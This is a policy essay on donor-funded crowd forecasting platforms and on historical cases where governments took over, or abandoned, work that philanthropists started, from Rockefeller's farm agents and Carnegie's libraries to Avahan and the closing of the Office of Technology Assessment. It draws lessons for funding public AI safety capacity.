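In the United States, donors paid for another public platform. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) started it in early 2020 as Foretell, a pilot focused on technology and security. In January 2022 it became part of INFER, a larger programme run by the University of Maryland laboratory ARLIS and the software company Cultivate Labs. INFER (2022) described the programme as already supporting US government policymakers. Two years later it moved to RAND.

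| Programme | Years | Run by | Paid for by |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARPA's tournament | 2011–2015 | IARPA and competing research teams | US government |
| Intelligence prediction market | 2010–2020 | US intelligence agencies | US government |
| Cosmic Bazaar | From 2020 | British government | British government |
| Foretell | 2020–2022 | CSET | CSET, itself largely donor-funded |
| INFER | 2022–2024 | ARLIS and Cultivate Labs | Open Philanthropy |
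| RAND Forecasting Initiative | From 2024, now closed | RAND and Cultivate Labs | Open Philanthropy |

Open Philanthropy recommended $7,993,780 over two years for the Maryland laboratory to develop two forecasting platforms. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Forecasting Platform* records a further $3.4 million over two years from August 2024. RAND's president could spend this money as he chose, and he put it into the platform. Together, the grants come to $11.4 million, or less than $3 million for each year they covered, which a national government could easily have afforded.

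In 2024, INFER still had only its public site, though it had hoped to add others on classified government networks (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024). In May 2025, RAND still wanted the platform to become the world's leading source of crowd forecasts on policy (RAND, 2025), but the platform has since shut down. The RAND Forecasting Initiative is now a read-only archive of the 298 questions it scored and its forecasters' accuracy rankings. The archive does not mention any agency taking over the platform.

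### Donor-funded forecasts of AI

Donors now pay for forecasts mainly through more specialised organisations. Tetlock co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and checks the experts' answers against events as they unfold. It also runs ForecastBench, a test of how well AI models forecast.

In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, the institute's chief executive wrote that experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress and that he was "underwhelmed" by their accuracy on such questions. The institute is now trying to use the panel to find the people who forecast AI best. Until it does, a government that relied on the average expert could prepare too late, so officials who are cautious about these forecasts aren't necessarily incompetent.

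Metaculus is a public platform where anyone can make predictions. In 2025 it launched an index that tracks AI's spread through society. Metaculus's donor funding includes $2.75 million from Open Philanthropy to improve the platform and another $532,400 for tournaments between people and AI models, according to Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus forecasting tournaments*. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the best AI systems in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though one result could have been chance. In May 2026 the professionals still led the individual systems.

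Epoch AI, which depends heavily on funding from Coefficient Giving, supplies the trend data that many forecasts start from. Trend data may be easier to use in a government document than a forecast, because an official can already check a count of chips sold but must wait until 2030 to check a forecast for that year.

Donor funding for forecasting has become less secure. Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026, although it still makes some forecasting grants from other funds. It had also promised $8–10 million for projects on AI forecasting and reasoning, but its *Request for Proposals* warned in February that it would fund fewer projects than planned.

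### Who uses them

A former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction site, thinks donors should stop funding forecasting altogether. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, have put nearly $100 million into the field. It argues that nobody can point to forecasts that led to demonstrably better decisions.

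The institute's chief executive replied that much of its influence is confidential. He said it had advised senior American national security officials and informed research at British and American agencies. He also mentioned presentations to the Congressional Budget Office, the American AI testing centre and Britain's technology ministry. The presentations show that officials were willing to listen, but none of this establishes that an agency changed a decision. The chief executive also has an interest in the answer, which he disclosed.

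The public evidence is more limited. The *International AI Safety Report*, written for policymakers, cites the institute's research prominently. Epoch has also done paid work for the European AI Office and the British technology ministry, which is better evidence of demand than a citation.

The clearest published example of a forecast affecting a decision involves a donor, Open Philanthropy. In one of the institute's tournaments, forecasters predicted that AI models would soon reach the top scores on most existing tests. According to the chief executive, this forecast helped persuade Open Philanthropy to ask for proposals for better tests. Some of those tests may eventually be useful to governments, but it was the donor that asked the question, paid for the forecast and acted on it.

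Governments also study the future without probabilities. In July 2026, Britain's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from slower progress than expected to a rapid take-off, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). Policymakers can use scenarios to test whether a plan would work in several different futures. This work is done in-house, but a minister can't use it to decide which future to spend the most money preparing for.

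### Free forecasts or unwanted probabilities

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why American agencies had made little use of crowd forecasts. They asked how such projects could become permanent and sorted the answers into five explanations, allowing an answer to fit more than one.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics, including weak incentives for analysts | 60% |
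| Decision-makers not interested in probabilities | 56% |
| Doubt or ignorance about how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| Platforms hard or slow to use | 8% |
| Methods hard to understand | 8% |

Some of the politics was personal, because the market gave junior analysts' views the same weight as senior analysts' and kept a record of who had been wrong. Nobody had the job of getting the forecasts into reports. One interviewee said that "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible." Another admitted to having thought of the participants as bored people without a real job.

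Free outside forecasts weren't among the five main explanations, and Samotin and colleagues reported no other explanation that was as common. This counts against displacement, but not decisively. Most interviewees had links to forecasting projects or to the researchers, nobody seems to have asked them directly about donors, and INFER was less than a year old when the study appeared.

The order of events is better evidence. The National Intelligence Council gave up the market, and the market's funding expired, before Open Philanthropy made its large grant to Maryland. Foretell opened in the market's last year, but it was a small public pilot and no substitute for a classified system. More importantly, analysts ignored free forecasts that their own colleagues were producing for them. If they had stopped using the market because outsiders offered equally good forecasts for free, we would expect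 them to have cited those outside forecasts.

Donors might still have delayed a replacement after 2022, because officials who wanted crowd forecasts could then use INFER. In *Collaborative Intelligence*, Turan, Hickman and Barrett (2024) urged the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to adopt crowd forecasting. Eight months later the office abolished its Strategic Futures Group, which produced a report on long-range global trends every four years. The director, Tulsi Gabbard, accused the group of injecting "partisan priorities" into intelligence, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025). The cut was part of a reorganisation meant to reduce the office to about 1,300 staff, down from nearly 2,000 in February. Politics is again a simpler explanation for the delay than donor funding.

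The closure of RAND's platform is a rough test of whether free forecasts kept agencies from building or buying their own. If they did, some agency should now start to do so. If none does, that would not fully rule out displacement, because an office that has just lost a third of its staff may be unable to replace what the donors provided.

### Buying, asking and acting

Buying forecasts is the easiest of the skills a government needs here, and AI will probably make it easier still. The institute's chief executive expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper before long, and to let officials use confidential documents that they couldn't show to a public crowd. Employing forecasters would then be a weaker sign of state capacity.

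Asking good questions is harder, because it requires knowing which decisions are coming. Suppose a testing agency can spend £2 million now to prepare for a dangerous AI ability that may appear within a year. If the ability appears, preparation will have avoided a £10 million emergency response. Preparing is worthwhile if the ability has more than a 20% chance of appearing, since 20% of £10 million is £2 million. A rise in the forecast from 40% to 60% therefore wouldn't affect the decision, but after a fall from 30% to 10%, the agency shouldn't prepare. It would then save £1 million on average, because it would keep the £2 million and face an expected emergency cost of £1 million.

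One interviewee complained that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether a chance is 20% or 40%. That is sometimes true, but an agency can't tell when unless it has worked out the probability at which its decision would change. A donor-funded forecaster can help with the arithmetic, but judging the costs and how much risk the public should bear is the government's job.

Even a forecast on a well-chosen question is useless if nobody can act on it. Many interviewees thought forecasts needed a senior champion, preferably someone who controls money, and 60% of all interviewees favoured requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Others feared that people would treat such a requirement as a formality. An agency could reduce that risk by recording, before it orders a forecast, which decision the forecast is for and what probability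 would change that decision. Anyone with access to the records could later check whether the agency had followed through. A small AI institute that did this with forecasts bought from outside would have more usable capacity than the American agencies had with their own 4,300 forecasters.

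## When governments took over what donors had started

RAND's forecasting platform seems to have closed without any agency taking it over, but governments have taken over other work that donors began. Handover is the most direct way for donors to crowd in public capacity, because the government ends up with staff and a service it did not have before.

Donors can make a handover possible by taking a risk that a government won't. Suppose a programme would cost £10 million a year and has a 20% chance of producing benefits worth £30 million a year. Without a trial, a government would refuse to fund it, because the expected benefit is £6 million a year. If a donor pays for a trial and it succeeds, the government can adopt a programme worth £20 million a year more than it costs. If the trial fails, taxpayers lose nothing. Rob Reich, the Stanford theorist, sees trials like this as a main justification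 for foundations.

Governments can run trials too, so the donor adds something only when officials can't or won't run them. In two of the five American cases considered here, the law stopped officials from spending public money on what the donor paid for.

### Farm agents and the Smith-Lever Act

In 1904 the US Department of Agriculture sent Seaman Knapp, a former college president, to Texas to help farmers cope with the boll weevil, an insect that was destroying their cotton. Knapp believed that farmers would ignore a model farm run at public expense, so he persuaded them to try better methods on their own land, with regular visits from an agent. His first federal budget was $40,000 (True 1928, *A History of Agricultural Extension Work in the United States*).

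The General Education Board, a foundation that John D. Rockefeller set up in 1902, wanted to improve southern schools but concluded that most farmers were too poor to pay taxes for them. It hoped to raise their incomes with Knapp's method. But Congress had provided money only for fighting the weevil, so the department couldn't pay for general farm education in states the insect hadn't reached. Under an agreement signed in April 1906, the board paid for agents in those states, and the department appointed and supervised them. These agents held federal commissions at $1 a year.

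The number of agents grew from 24 in 1906 to 157 in 1908, when the board paid 85 of them. By 1914 there were 1,138, and states, counties and local groups had become the largest source of money. They provided 42% of the $970,479 spent on the southern work that year, the federal government 38% and the board 19%. By then the board had appropriated about $926,000 in total.

Farmers who took part reported cotton and corn yields about 80% above the general average in 1912. That probably exaggerates what the methods achieved, because the farmers had volunteered and the figures cover only those who sent in reports. But the reported yields persuaded many counties to pay for an agent.

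In 1914 some members of Congress discovered the arrangement and objected. *Philanthropy and Progressive Era State Building through Agricultural Extension Work* (Malczewski, 2013) quotes William Kenyon of Iowa, who complained that the head of the programme received $1 a month from the government and $625 from Rockefeller money. Senator John Sharp Williams of Mississippi generally supported private funding but feared it would bring "a certain, perhaps dominating, influence upon the officials themselves".

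The Smith-Lever Act, which became law that May, created a national system of agricultural extension, meaning practical teaching for farmers outside college. Each state received $10,000 a year without having to match it. The states also shared a sum that began at $600,000 and rose to $4.1 million over seven years, which they had to match dollar for dollar. Individual contributions to the match had to come from within the state, a condition Congress intended partly to keep the board out.

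In June, Congress raised the federal budget for the southern work from $375,000 to $673,240 to replace the board's money. Southern state colleges took over nearly all the agents. The service has lasted more than a century, and Choices' *Cooperative Extension System Trends and Economic Impacts on US Agriculture* describes it as still a partnership of federal, state and local government.

The increase of about $298,000 was more than one and a half times what the board had contributed that year. This looks like crowding in, but it may also be a sign of displacement. Congress found the money as soon as it decided to refuse Rockefeller's, so it might have found some of it earlier if Rockefeller hadn't been paying. The board's money probably added the most around 1906, when federal funds couldn't pay for the work in the states where the board worked, and the least by 1914.

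We also don't know how much would have happened without the board. The government had paid for the first agents. Julius Rosenwald, a Chicago businessman, had offered $1,000 to each of 100 counties that hired an agent. By mid-1914, the northern and western states had 203 county agents under a separate federal programme. Lang found that many state agricultural colleges already ran extension programmes and that the Act was a compromise among several interests.

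The board seems to have influenced the design of the service more than Congress's decision to create one. An earlier bill would only have funded extension departments in the colleges. Supporters of Knapp's programme feared that this would disrupt their work, and the revised bill of September 1913 required the colleges to agree their plans with the Department of Agriculture. The board's agents had helped Knapp's programme grow large enough to be worth protecting.

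The handover gave state legislatures more control over whom the service reached. In 1906 the board's money helped hire the first two Black agents. In 1914 the Senate voted to ban racial discrimination in the new service, but House and Senate negotiators removed the ban. Each legislature could choose which college received the money, and southern states had largely stopped Black citizens from voting. A donor that hands over a service may therefore be unable to protect the people it meant to help.

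### Hookworm and county health departments

In 1909 Rockefeller gave $1 million for a campaign against hookworm, an intestinal parasite that causes anaemia and exhaustion. Later surveys found it in about 40% of the rural southern children tested. Wickliffe Rose, who ran the campaign, had the larger aim of convincing southern states that they needed permanent health departments. Hookworm was easy to treat and people could see its eggs under a microscope, so he hoped it would persuade them.

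Before the campaign, no southern state had a health agency with even one full-time officer and continuing powers to monitor disease and regulate sanitation, according to *How the Struggle for Public Health in the Jim Crow South* (Elman, Feltey and colleagues, 2024). The campaign paid for a director and staff in each of 11 states but attached them to the state's own board of health. It also made counties pay the local costs of its temporary clinics.

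Counties often resisted paying. The Arkansas director, whose state legislature held out until 1913, advanced cash for clinics and feared he would not be repaid. The Tennessee director asked the campaign not to publicise which counties had agreed to build school toilets, because taxpayers would protest. But some counties paid readily, especially in North Carolina, and the clinics drew large crowds.

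The hookworm campaign ended abruptly in December 1914, leaving behind state agencies that Elman and colleagues call fledgling. *The Rockefeller Sanitary Commission and Hookworm in the American South* (2014) concludes that the campaign had too little time and money to reach every county or meet its goals. The new Rockefeller Foundation continued the work and often paid the salaries of public health staff in government offices for a limited period.

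According to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Public Health: How the Fight Against Hookworm Helped Build a System*, by 1939 the foundation had spent more than $2.7 million on rural health, and more than 1,370 American counties had full-time health directors, up from a handful 30 years earlier. The federal government provided $1 million for rural health units in 1934. A year later, the Social Security Act authorised $8 million a year for state and local health services, about three times what the foundation had spent on rural health in three decades.

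In 1939 the US Surgeon General gave the foundation much of the credit for showing that full-time local health services were worthwhile. The foundation printed his praise in a confidential bulletin for its trustees, so the evidence is not fully independent. The Depression and Roosevelt's New Deal would probably have brought more federal money for health even without the foundation's work. *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia* makes the more modest claim that the campaign strengthened reforms progressive southerners had already begun.

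*Rural health in the Progressive Era* (Fox and Grigoriadis, 2022) provides the best statistical evidence. It compares areas with different rates of hookworm and different kinds of county health organisation, before and after the campaign. The campaign had a larger effect on human capital outcomes, such as education, where public and private bodies ran the county organisation together. Where the county organisation was independent, the effect was negative or statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is evidence that donors and governments can complement each other, but counties that welcomed a partner may have been better run from the start. The study also measures only the benefit to residents, so it does not show whether the counties would have set up health departments without Rockefeller.

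### Carnegie's libraries

Andrew Carnegie, the steel manufacturer, made public funding a condition of his gifts. Between 1886 and 1917, he and his foundation committed about $41 million to build 1,679 public libraries in the United States. Under his usual terms, the town had to provide a site and promise to spend a tenth of the gift every year on running the library, so after ten years it would have spent as much as Carnegie. If every town had made this promise, together they would have owed about $4 million a year.

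The condition required a town council to vote for the annual spending before any money arrived. This usually meant a tax, so Carnegie learned early whether local people wanted a library enough to pay for one. More than 200 towns that began the process never took the money.

Carnegie had much less control once a library was built, and some towns spent less than they had promised. The pledges were also fixed in dollars. American prices roughly doubled between 1915 and 1920, so a town that kept its promise exactly was providing about half as much in real terms by 1920. In 1916 the economist Alvin Johnson reported to Carnegie's foundation that many of the libraries lacked trained librarians, and the foundation stopped making new building grants the following year. Similarly, a donor who equips a public AI laboratory could find that the agency pays for electricity but never hires anyone who can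 use the computers.

Some states had allowed towns to tax for public libraries since the middle of the nineteenth century, before Carnegie began funding them. To estimate what he added, researchers could compare library spending in towns that accepted his offer with spending in towns that turned it down. The comparison would somewhat overstate his effect, because the towns that refused were presumably less interested in libraries.

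### Removing uranium from Vinča

Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, and the former senator Sam Nunn set up the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in 2001 to reduce the danger from nuclear and other weapons. One of its first projects concerned the Vinča Institute near Belgrade, which held 48 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for about two bombs. The Yugoslav government would release the uranium only if it also got help with the site's used reactor fuel. American officials could pay to remove bomb material, but they had no authority to pay to clean up the used fuel.

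NTI promised $5 million for the work at Vinča. In August 2002 the American, Russian and Yugoslav governments, working with the International Atomic Energy Agency, moved the uranium to Russia. In May 2004 the US Department of Energy announced the Global Threat Reduction Initiative, a programme to secure and remove such material around the world, with more than $450 million. The programme later removed or disposed of several tonnes of it. The used fuel left Vinča in 2010.

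NTI's effect on the removal is unusually clear, because its money met a condition that was blocking the deal and that the American government couldn't lawfully meet. Its effect on the 2004 programme is much less certain. The United States had already removed about 600 kg of uranium from Kazakhstan in 1994. It had been discussing the return of Soviet-supplied fuel with Russia since 1999, and it helped move uranium out of Romania and Bulgaria in 2003. The attacks of September 2001 had also made nuclear terrorism a priority for both American parties.

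The $450 million in public money comes to $90 for each of the donors' $5 million, but crediting NTI with all of it assumes that the programme would not have happened otherwise. If NTI raised the chance of such a programme by 5 percentage points, the expected gain was $22.5 million, or $4.50 for each donor dollar. That would still be an excellent return, but nobody knows the actual increase, which could be zero or far more than 5 points.

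### The COVID Tracking Project

In March 2020 journalists at The Atlantic and a group of volunteers began adding up coronavirus tests, cases and deaths from state websites, because the federal government was not publishing complete national figures. Their COVID Tracking Project grew to include hundreds of volunteers and received foundation grants. Newspapers, researchers and the White House used its data. Much of the labour was unpaid, so the grants would understate the resources the project used.

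The project stopped collecting data on 7 March 2021, exactly a year after it began. Its leaders argued that this work should be the federal government's job and that federal data had improved enough to replace theirs. They spent the last weeks explaining to users how the federal figures worked and where they differed from the states'.

The project transferred no money or staff to the government, and no agency signed an agreement to continue its work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already ran its own tracker, and the health department had begun publishing detailed figures for individual hospitals in December 2020. The project may have pushed officials to improve by showing every day what they were failing to publish, but they also had a strong reason to improve in the pandemic itself, which killed hundreds of thousands of Americans in its first year.

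In Buchanan's Samaritan's dilemma, the helper can't credibly threaten to stop helping. The project's leaders did stop, but only once they thought people would no longer suffer for it, which made the decision much easier. Officials could also still use Johns Hopkins University's count, which continued until March 2023. The public health emergency expired two months later, ending the federal government's power to require some of the data.

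### Conditions for a handover

The five cases suggest some conditions that a donor could look for, or write into a grant.

| Case | Binding public contribution | Legal authority | Domestic constituency | Staff transferred | Fixed end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm agents | Yes, states had to match most federal money from 1915 | Smith-Lever Act | Farmers, banks and merchants | Nearly all | No, Congress ended the donor's role |
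| County health | Counties paid clinic costs, with no lasting duty | Varied by state | Weak at first, then growing | Some already worked inside public bodies | Campaign ended in 1914, but donor support continued |
| Carnegie libraries | Yes, a tenth of the gift each year | State laws and council votes | Local readers | None, towns hired their own | Yes, a single gift |
| Vinča | None | Gap in American law for the clean-up | Few voters, but strong support in Congress | None | Yes, a single project |
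| COVID data | None | Emergency powers, some of which lapsed | Very large during the pandemic | None | Yes, announced about a month ahead |

The extension service and the libraries probably met the most important conditions. Both had regular public money and local users who would notice if it stopped. Vinča shows that a handover can happen without most of these conditions, at least when the donor solves a single problem and the government already cares about the subject.

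In all five cases, some public body was already doing related work before the handover. The Department of Agriculture had agents, southern states had boards of health, towns had libraries, and federal agencies were removing uranium and counting infections. No government adopted a function that a donor had created from nothing. This is encouraging for donors in Britain, where AISI could take over a useful test or tool, but less so for donors in a country with no testing agency.

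#### Writing a matching clause

A matching clause doesn't guarantee new public spending. If a town already spends $1,000 a year on a reading room, it can close the room, accept Carnegie's $10,000 and keep its promise without spending anything extra. A donor can prevent this by requiring the town to spend more than it did the previous year, although officials might have planned an increase anyway.

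Matching also favours governments that already have money. The Smith-Lever Act partly avoided this by giving every state its first $10,000 unconditionally. An AI donor could similarly pay for a government's first two experts and require a match for the rest.

A donor can withdraw gradually. Suppose a public testing laboratory costs £4 million a year. The donor pays all of it in the first year, then £3 million, £2 million, £1 million and nothing, while the government makes up the difference. The donor spends £10 million in all. The government has to add £1 million to its budget each year from the second year to the fifth, which is easier than finding £4 million at once, and the donor learns in the second year whether the government is willing to pay. This works only if the donor would stop funding the laboratory when the government refuses. Carnegie was in a better position to stop than most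 AI safety donors are, because it was not an emergency for a town to go without a library.

### The cases people remember

All five cases are well known because a government did eventually take on the work. Foundations like to tell such stories. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Jodi Nelson and Fay Twersky of the Arthur M. Blank Family Foundation credit philanthropy with helping to start hospice care and to spread CPR and the 911 emergency number, which governments and markets then expanded. They may well be right, but they don't say how many similar projects ended when the grants did.

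Later accounts also exaggerate some successes. Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, writes that the five-year campaign "nearly eliminated" hookworm disease in the South. The Rockefeller Archive Center, which keeps the campaign's records, says that the campaign's leaders never really expected to eradicate the disease and often counted people as cured because they had received medicine.

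A list of conditions for a successful handover can mislead if it is drawn only from successes. Suppose donors start 200 projects, 160 of them with a matching clause, and governments adopt 15% of each kind. They adopt 24 projects with the clause and 6 without. Anyone who studied only those 30 projects would find the clause in 80% of them and might conclude that it helped, although it made no difference. To learn whether a condition matters, researchers would have to start from a foundation's complete list of grants and follow every project, including those that governments declined or later abandoned.

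The five conditions are therefore better treated as questions than as proven causes of success. The first two are still worth taking seriously, because a government can't run a service for long without money and legal authority. The case for transferring staff is weaker, because towns ran libraries for decades without taking on anyone from Carnegie's office. Staff transfers probably matter more for AI testing, where few people know how to do the work.

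### A proposal for an interim AI institution

David Evan Harris and Anamitra Deb propose a larger handover in *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (2024), published by the Canadian think tank CIGI. They argue that governments are too slow to build an international body for AI, so donors should build one now and give it to the United Nations later. Harris teaches at Berkeley and used to work at Meta. Deb works for Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that funds work on technology policy.

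Under the proposal, one or more donors would give tens of millions of dollars to support 50 to 60 experts in one place for three years. The experts would help governments write compatible AI laws, design a licensing system that countries could adopt, develop ways to detect harm, and bring together the organisations that set technical standards. The institution would also record its successes and failures to guide whatever replaced it. The UN could take ownership after three years or sooner.

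The budget is plausible. At $200,000 a year each, 55 experts would cost $33 million over three years. At the $346,000 Resolution pays at its second listed level, they would cost $57 million. The UN would therefore take on a salary bill of roughly $11–19 million a year.

No government would have to contribute to that bill in advance. Harris and Deb see this as an advantage, because collecting promises from many governments takes years. But the institution could then operate for three years without anyone learning whether member states would pay for it, whereas Carnegie found out whether governments would pay before he funded a building.

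The institution would have no legal authority. It could draft and test a licensing system, but only governments could make companies apply for a licence. That may be enough for the early work, since Knapp's agents couldn't compel farmers either. But a UN takeover would be a problem if the institution's usefulness depended on laws that member states hadn't passed.

The institution would have a small constituency. Legislators and regulators in countries with few AI experts would probably value the help, and Harris and Deb say that even Californian legislators lack access to people who understand both the technology and the law. But few voters would notice if the institution closed, whereas farmers would have noticed losing an agent who visited every month.

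The plan does better on staff and timing. A single team with its own premises would be easier to transfer than experts scattered among several charities, and the institution would follow UN working practices from the start. The paper doesn't explain, however, how the experts would move to UN contracts or whether they would accept UN pay. The three-year limit applies only to the first round of funding, and the institution might become independent if the UN doesn't take it over. A donor who had already spent $50 million would then be under pressure to keep paying.

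The proposal therefore partly meets two of the five conditions, staff and an end date, and could gain a modest constituency. It lacks a binding public contribution and legal authority. Donors could improve it by withholding the third year's money until, say, ten governments had promised to share the cost of the fourth.

The historical examples in the paper are also closer to continuing donor support than to handovers. In 1997, when the United States owed the UN more than $1 billion, Turner announced a gift of $1 billion. He used it to create the UN Foundation, which still raises private money for UN causes. The Gates Foundation gave the World Health Organization $531 million in 2018–19, second only to the American government's $893 million. Both gifts increased what international bodies could do.

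A smaller example in the paper fits its argument better. Philanthropic money helped pay for the UN's 38-member advisory body on AI, which could start work without waiting for contributions from member states. The advisory body later recommended an international scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Governments had been discussing such a panel for some time and might have agreed to it anyway. But in this case the donors paid for a temporary group inside an existing institution, and the member states decided to set up a permanent body.

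## When handover fails or governments walk away

People mostly remember the handovers that worked. In other cases, governments have taken over programmes and run them badly, or changed them to fit their own budgets and rules. Governments can also stop funding well-run programmes that become political targets. Donors sometimes step in then, which may save the work or make it easier for the government to give it up.

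### Contract teachers in Kenya

In 2009 the Kenyan government announced that it would pay for extra primary school teachers on short contracts. Researchers working with an NGO in western Kenya had found that such teachers raised pupils' test scores. Contract teachers also cost much less than civil-service teachers, and a school could refuse to renew the contract of one who did badly.

In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) tested whether providing an extra teacher would still work when the government ran the programme. They randomly divided 192 state schools into three equal groups. One group got no extra teacher, one got a teacher through the Ministry of Education, and one got a teacher through World Vision, an international charity. The contracts were identical, and the programme ran for 17 months from June 2010.

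| | Ministry | World Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on test scores, adjusted for earlier scores | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Effect on test scores, unadjusted | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Average delay in paying salaries | 3.0 months | 2.1 months |
| Teachers whose school had a monitoring visit | 85% | 96% |
| Teachers who thought the union represented them | 38% | 15% |

The effects are measured in standard deviations relative to schools that got no extra teacher. A gain of 0.18 would move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 57th percentile, while a gain of 0.02 is indistinguishable from zero.

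The contrast depends on adjusting for starting scores, which happened to be higher in the ministry's schools. Without that adjustment, the two effects are nearly the same. Bold and colleagues checked the random draw and the test data, found no serious errors and concluded that the imbalance was due to chance. The adjusted figures are therefore better, but even the adjusted gap is only moderately certain.

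They then looked for reasons why the ministry's teachers had achieved less. These teachers were somewhat better educated than World Vision's. They were also more likely to be friends or relatives of the school's staff or managers, which might suggest favouritism, but neither difference was clearly related to pupils' progress. Late pay was clearly related to it, and one extra month of delay was associated with a loss equal to about a third of the gap in progress between the ministry's pupils and World Vision's.

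Politics seems to have mattered more. In October 2010, four months into the trial, the government gave in to outside pressure and hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The teachers' union sued and called strikes, and in September 2011 the government agreed to make all 18,000 permanent. The deal did not cover the teachers in the experiment, but those working for the ministry may have expected similar treatment, which would have given them less reason to worry about whether their school would renew their contracts.

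In the ministry's schools, the effect on test scores was 0.25 to 0.3 standard deviations lower where the teacher had contact with the union or worked alongside one of the 18,000. World Vision's schools showed no such pattern. Bold and colleagues attribute roughly half the gap to the political backlash. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the main result, because contact with the union was not randomly assigned.

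The ministry could apparently run the programme well when it hired teachers centrally, paid them the higher of two salaries and trained the school's management committee to supervise them. Scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations under this combination, but only four schools had it, so the figure is very uncertain. The national programme left out the training, so it most resembled a version that had produced no measurable benefit.

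Kenya's government created 18,000 posts and made them permanent. This made the programme a great success in budget terms, but permanent jobs removed the incentive that was supposed to make contract teachers effective. An AI agency could similarly adopt a non-profit's tests without the conditions that made them useful, such as the freedom to hire quickly or publish an unwelcome result. Opposition could also grow with scale. AI companies cooperate with METR's voluntary evaluations, but they would have more reason to fight a compulsory programme that used the same tests.

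### Avahan in India

The Gates Foundation prepared carefully for the handover of Avahan, an HIV prevention programme it started in India in 2003. Avahan paid local charities and community groups to send peer educators to sex workers, men who have sex with men and other people at high risk. These organisations also distributed condoms and treated sexually transmitted infections. *From me to HIV* reports that the foundation intended from the start to transfer the projects to the Indian government. It handed over 10% of them in 2009, 20% in 2011 and 70% in 2012.

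The staged transfer gave the foundation time to correct mistakes before most of the projects moved. According to *Transitioning a Large Scale HIV/AIDS Prevention Program to Local Stakeholders*, the foundation's staff also stressed the need for money set aside for the transfer, continued support for projects afterwards, and a team in India that knew the officials.

*The Avahan Transition* (Ozawa, Singh and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 80 of the local projects transferred to the government in 2011 and 2012. Most had adopted the government's budgets, staffing structure and reporting forms by the time of the transfer. The average project scored 81 out of 100 for readiness.

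Basic services continued after the transfer. Ozawa and colleagues compared the year before it with the six months after. Peer educators reached about three quarters of people each month, with no clear change between the two periods, and the projects kept distributing about 38 condoms a month per person served. Projects that were better prepared for the transfer performed better afterward.

However, managers had less freedom than before. Avahan had let projects adapt their budgets to local needs, but the state agencies that took over seldom did. Avahan had also tried to pay projects on time, but in the first year under the government, 54% of the projects in a follow-up survey had cash-flow problems that affected their work at least sometimes. A few projects closed, and others split or merged, in some cases to fit the government's rules on size.

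Late payment had been a problem in Kenya too. It is easy to overlook when planning a technical handover, but an AI laboratory that can't pay for computing until three months after a model's release is of little use for early warning.

Six months is a short time to judge a handover, particularly if the foundation was still helping. Ozawa and colleagues had figures on peer educators' contacts for only 55 projects, and none for those that closed early. Avahan is good evidence that a government can take over a large donor programme without an immediate loss of service. How the services fared over the following years is much less certain.

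### Congress closes its technology office

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise its committees on science and technology. The office produced nearly 750 reports and papers in its lifetime, and by 1995 it had about 200 staff and a budget of $22 million, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*. That year the new Republican majority, which had promised to cut congressional staff, ended the office's funding, and it closed in September.

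Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it still exists on paper. The House bill that would put the American AI testing centre into law would make the centre harder to abolish, but a later Congress could close it the same way, by providing no money.

According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, the Senate Republican Policy Committee argued that many of the office's duties "could probably be picked up" by the Congressional Research Service. This is a rare case of politicians openly saying that another provider made a public body unnecessary, though the provider was another part of Congress rather than a charity. They already wanted to cut staff, so the argument may have been more of an excuse than a reason.

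The replacement was slow to arrive. Congress's auditor, GAO, began carrying out technology assessments in 2002. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Sargent, 2020) counts 16 by 2019, or fewer than one a year. In 2019, after Congress had gone more than two decades without a large technology assessment team, GAO set up a new office for this work and planned to expand it from 49 to 140 analysts.

The partial replacement also seems to have made a full one less likely. In 2018 Congress asked for a study of its need for scientific advice. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) explains that the National Academy of Public Administration, which did the study, did not consider reviving the old office because GAO had been building up its own capacity since 2002. A donor-funded body that did some of a closed agency's work could have the same effect.

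Donors later filled part of the gap through TechCongress and research centres such as CSET, but these appeared some twenty years after the closure, so they can't have caused it. AAAS fellows were already working in Congress in 1995, yet the Republican committee pointed to the Congressional Research Service as the substitute. Donor-funded help also didn't stop GAO from expanding in 2019.

That help also differs from what Congress lost. The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized* notes that every project at the old office began with a request from a congressional committee. A fellow usually works for a single office or committee, and a research centre can choose subjects that interest its donors.

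### The end of 18F

18F was a federal team that helped other agencies build software and websites. The Trump administration closed it on 1 March 2025, when it had about 90 staff. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F* (2025) reports that an official emailed staff at one in the morning to say their office was "non-critical". The email cited orders to reduce the federal workforce and cut consulting work. Weeks earlier, Elon Musk had announced that 18F was "deleted" while sharing a post that called it a "far left government computer office". The post referred to 18F's work on Direct File, a free tax-filing service.

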